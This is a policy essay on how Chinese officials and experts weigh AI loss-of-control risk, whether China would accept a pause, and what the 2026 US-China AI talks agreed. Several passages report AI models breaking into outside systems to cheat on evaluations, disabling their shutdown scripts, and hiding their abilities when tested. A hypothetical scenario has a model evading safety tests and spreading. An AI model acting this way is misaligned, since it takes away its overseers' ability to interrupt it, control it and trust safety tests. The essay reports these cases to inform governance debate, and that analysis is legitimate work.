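In a November 2025 report summarised by Concordia AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, gave "medium-low priority" to the risk that AGI might become self-aware or escape human control. CAICT was setting priorities for governance, not replying to a Western proposal, but a regulator who accepted its ranking would see little reason for a pause.

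CAICT ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are much less severe, but they are likely and involve mature technology, so CAICT ranked them higher, at medium. It reserved high priority for serious and likely risks that already appear in current systems. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

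One weakness is that counting both likelihood and maturity marks down a risk from technology that doesn't exist yet twice, since such a risk will nearly always look unlikely in the near term. A small chance of catastrophe can also matter more than a near-certain data leak. Regulators can reasonably put off a very severe risk that is unlikely in the near term only if they will have time to act once it becomes likely.

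The events of 2026 make it harder to count on having that time. In the same issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI described PACEbench, a test of hacking ability developed by Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions. None of the seven frontier models they tested could get past real cyber defences, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant real-world threat. According to Chen, OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. The two assessments used different tests, but OpenAI's announcement came less than a year after Concordia AI's summary.

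AI systems have also gone beyond limits that people had set in real incidents. In July an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, Euronews reported. In September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents are far from the catastrophe that CAICT rated as very severe, but CAICT's own method gives high priority to serious risks that current systems already show. The milder forms of loss of control therefore probably belong higher in the ranking. The likelihood of an irreversible loss is still a matter of judgement.

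Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. In an essay that Concordia AI covered alongside CAICT's report, he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, subject to strict criteria. He wants this power to exist before the danger is certain, but he was not asking for a suspension now. He also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all.

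### Development first

In a speech at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum on 26 May 2023, Robin Li of Baidu expressed fear of losing control of AI but still wanted China to press ahead. Concordia AI believed he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to mention loss of control in public. Li called for countries with advanced AI to cooperate on rules, but he also said that "only by first going up to the cards table" could one gain a say and enter the global competition.

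Li's reasoning also applies to the pause letter, which came out two months before the speech, though Concordia AI did not present the speech as a reply to it. If a country needs strong models to influence the rules, it gives up that influence by stopping while it is behind. Americans who want to set the rules from a position of strength reason similarly, and as long as both sides do, neither will want to slow down first.

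Gao Wen put the case for development more bluntly at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, so he advises the government but does not speak for it. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), which draws on South China Morning Post reporting, quotes him as saying "Development is paramount." He thought regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy and should not curb progress over any single worry. The state news agency's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), mentions neither Gao nor the argument over a slowdown, which is a small reason not to treat his remarks as an official announcement.

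Gao objects to restricting development itself, and his objection is unrelated to American chip controls. He would still have the same reason to refuse if Washington lifted the controls and offered to slow down on equal terms.

Gao did make an exception that would let regulators restrict systems that might go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. That could cover a lot, including the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit, since an AI that builds its successor might well give it different goals. The Hong Kong panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Gao and Amodei may therefore be closer on the most dangerous systems than the headlines suggest, although Gao would restrict a type of system and Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress.

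Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the panel, gave what is probably the best reply to Gao when he warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. If so, a rule that applies only to systems able to rewrite their goals could take effect too late. Gao's approach needs tests to identify such systems beforehand, but Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

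Another panellist, Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety rules. The comparison supports more restraint than Gong drew from it. Regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and they sometimes ground a whole fleet after a crash, as Chinese regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

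Relying on market forces here is also odd, because Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety, and Liu Shengyu keeps working because he expects DeepSeek's competitors to carry on without him. Gong's demand for evidence is more reasonable, and the mandatory incident reporting he calls for would help supply it.

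## What limits on AI might China agree to with other countries?

China accepted one narrow limit on AI in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Since then Chinese officials have called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control, and Chinese experts have proposed ways to halt particular experiments and systems. China could accept most of these limits without slowing AI development overall, so it is much more likely to agree to them than to a general pause.

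### What officials have asked for

Xi, the highest-ranking Chinese official to speak on this, called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, as quoted in MIRI's memo on Chinese statements. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems so that AI always stays under human control.

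Ambassador Zhang Jun had asked the UN Security Council for something similar in 2023, in a speech that spoke of a "stop button" and compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse". A stop button halts something already running, so the phrase fits an emergency measure better than a ban on building AI.

The most detailed official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. The framework is not legally binding. One of its five principles repeats Xi's July list almost word for word, so the framework is better read as technical advice based on the leadership's position than as independent evidence of concern.

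TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". But it warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape their foresight and control. It cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. In other reported cases, models detected that they were in a test and hid what they could do, or broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

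The word *anquan* means both safety and security, and these cases help clarify how TC260 uses it. A model that disables its own shutdown script is not a censorship problem, so TC260 and Western safety researchers mean at least partly the same thing by human control. But TC260's catalogue of risks also includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese negotiator could therefore raise American chip controls as an AI safety issue, and an American negotiator would probably refuse to discuss them as one.

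In November 2026 the Party journal *Qiushi* carried a warning about an "intelligence explosion", but it did not call for slowing down.

### What experts have proposed

Chinese experts have been more specific about what to stop. The clearest proposal came in a November 2025 report on AI governance by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the CAC organises. Zeng Yi led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 people contributed. According to Concordia AI, the experts recommended international emergency protocols under which governments could suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. They also wanted joint restrictions on AI in chemical, biological, nuclear and missile work, and a system of cross-border warnings under the United Nations.

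Concordia AI thought the report might influence the CAC because the conference has close ties to the regulator. It also noted that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. This suggests the experts were much more concerned with AI safety than the officials at the same conference.

Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" would let the State Council suspend specific high-risk AI technologies, but it has less institutional backing. It appeared in an academic journal, and Zhou presented it as a step to take after China passes a comprehensive AI law. Concordia AI does not think the legislature treats that law as urgent.

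In August 2023, Zhou's research office published an unofficial draft AI law with a "negative list" of the riskiest products and services. According to Concordia AI, companies would need a government permit to research or develop anything on the list, and they would have to show that they could prevent loss of control. Like the statement from the Oxford dialogue two months later, the draft puts the burden of proof on developers and has a regulator decide whether they have met it.

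### An emergency stop and a ban in advance

Most of these proposals would stop a system after evidence of danger appears, whereas the superintelligence statement would forbid one before anybody builds it.

Suppose a company is about to train a model that will be able to do most of its developers' research. The developers don't know that the model will behave well whenever it can detect that it is being tested.

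Under an emergency-stop rule, the company is allowed to train the model. The model detects its safety tests and passes them, so the company releases it. Some weeks later, copies of the model break into outside computers. The company reports the incident and the government orders it to suspend the model, so the rule works, but only after the damage has begun. If the company had published the model's weights, the order could not recall the downloaded copies.

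Under a ban in advance, the company can't start training until scientists broadly agree that such a system is safe and the public supports it. That doesn't happen, so the model is never trained and nobody suffers a break-in. But the company would have to wait just as long if the model were harmless. The ban also works only if someone classifies the model as superintelligence before it exists. If regulators expect the model to fall short of superintelligence, the company can go ahead, and the ban gives them no way to stop it later.

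Regulators may be able to act before a model is released if a suspicious test result is enough to trigger an emergency stop, but they will often be too late if they have to wait for a real incident. Concordia AI's summaries give no precise trigger for either Chinese proposal. The conference report refers to identified catastrophic risks, and Zhou wants strict criteria to prevent abuse. TC260's examples of models that hide their abilities are a good reason not to make the criteria too strict.

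An emergency stop suits a government that puts development first, since nothing slows down until there is evidence of danger. It also suits a country that is behind, because the leading companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first. For now, the rule would probably stop American models before Chinese ones, which might make it attractive to Beijing but difficult to get Washington to accept.

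China does not oppose every ban in advance. The nuclear agreement is one, and so are the restrictions on weapons work that the conference's experts proposed. These forbid a use of AI, apply equally to both sides and do not slow either side's commercial progress, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid a capability that companies in both countries are trying to build.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

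The current talks began with President Trump's visit to China in May. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to have a broader aim in mind when he said before the visit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

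The governments published more in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a channel for telling each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title does not mean the two countries are negotiating over AI that outperforms all humans. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

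Lee pointed out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Only Trump's word supports the claim about China, though nothing China published at the summit contradicts it.

It is unclear whether the talks promised for November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet, and she referred the question to the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that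 the talks were still "due" and that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi then discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the accounts of what they settled do not match:

- In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency's record, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The record does not mention an agreement on AI.
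- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", without specifying any.
- Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

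Bessent's version is the most specific, and it is believable because a Chinese government white paper from November 2025 also called for keeping weapons under human control. But it is one side's description of an unpublished understanding. The "guardrails" report is even weaker evidence, particularly since Trump used the same trip to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the officials' dialogue. The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange.

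### Is a stronger agreement possible?

MIRI is among the optimists. Its memo cites Chinese statements going back to 2017 as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Besides Xi and Zhang Jun, it quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and Premier Li Qiang, who wanted a global governance framework as soon as possible. The speakers are senior and have said much the same thing for years to both Chinese and foreign audiences.

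The memo is good evidence that China wants to talk and to help write the rules, but it gives little reason to think China would accept the halt to superintelligence that MIRI wants, because none of the officials it quotes proposed one. MIRI also has to explain why a government worried about losing control of AI still makes development its first priority, and why its foreign ministry responded to the September calls for a slowdown by complaining about fear-mongering.

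Lee thinks Americans misunderstand the Chinese debate by assuming it resembles their own, which is about how fast companies should advance relative to their ability to test and secure their models. In China, according to Lee, the argument is between control and speed. The security ministry and the CAC worry that AI will weaken the Party's hold on information and social order, and Lee questions whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". The industrial ministries want rapid adoption, with a target of over 70% for new smart devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee thinks a smaller group concerned with frontier risks has far less authority than either camp.

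This explains how Beijing can regulate chatbots strictly and still race to build better ones. It is a weaker explanation of the nuclear agreement and of Framework 3.0, in which a CAC-supervised committee worries about models that resist shutdown. Lee mentions the framework's concern about loss of control, so Lee and MIRI disagree mostly about how much weight such concerns carry. Judging by the evidence from 2026, Lee is probably closer to the truth. China may sincerely want to stop runaway systems and have no interest in slowing down other AI development.

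Both readings also have to account for the US position. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and Bessent said in November that American companies must keep their lead. Because the United States did not offer a slowdown, the failure to agree on one is little evidence of what China would accept. *AI Safety: Little Hope for a US-China Deal* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published before the September summit, predicted little agreement. That forecast was fair, but it would have been just as fair if only one of the two governments had been unwilling to make a deal.

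Concordia AI's own analysis, published a week after the May summit, was more cautious than MIRI's. Concordia AI thought the new dialogue could lead to "more substantive breakthroughs", but that this would depend partly on the agenda and the participants, which neither government had disclosed. It also listed recommendations from Chinese specialists, none of which was for a pause, and warned that the specialists' views were not official policy.

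Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and a way to communicate about incidents. One of her reasons is that a country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia and work out its operational details. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so even there he wanted agreed red lines for a technology that both sides will keep using. The September incident channel is close to what Xiao asked for, which suggests these specialists' views are a fairly good guide to what Beijing will accept.

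China's attitude can also change. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first gave American proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly out of anger at export controls. It became willing to talk after seeing that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. The controls were still in place, so they do not rule out every agreement. But a country that talks because it has little to lose may not be willing to stop a valuable model.

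### Verification and reciprocity

The stricter the limit, the more each country would have to see of the other's laboratories.

| Limit | What the other side would need to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | Very little, since each side reports its own | No agreed threshold, and a temptation to keep quiet |
| Human decisions on nuclear or major military action | How command systems work | Military secrecy |
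| Halting a model's release | Whether outsiders can use it | The company may go on using it internally |
| Halting a training run | What particular data centres are computing | Commercial and military secrets |
| Banning superintelligence | All large data centres, indefinitely | The same secrets, plus an agreed definition |

The 2026 talks have reached the first two rows of the table, where each side mostly has to trust the other. Even the incident channel needs an agency in each government that can assess a model, decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, and get other departments to act. Without such agencies, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An agreed emergency stop would require much more, including tests that both governments accept and a way to confirm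 that a suspended model is off.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the specialists Concordia AI summarised, made reciprocity her first condition. She supports exchanges on incidents, evaluation methods and attempts to break models' safeguards. But she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Dario Amodei's plan comes close to what she rejects, because democracies would first agree on standards among themselves and then approach China.

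Reciprocity would also be uncomfortable for China. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. A mutual exchange would presumably include those results. The countries could begin with the "parallel" exercises Xiao suggests, in which each works through the same emergency separately and neither has to reveal its models.

American policy has been moving away from reciprocity. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries on AI supply chains. China News Service (2026) reported that she objected to "closed and exclusive small circles".

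China's preferred alternative is a system centred on the United Nations. That looks unachievable for now because Trump opposes global rules, but China does not insist on it. Xinhua's Japanese service (2026) reported that on 28 September China's foreign ministry stressed the UN's central role and, in the same answer, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly. The next opportunity for direct talks is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
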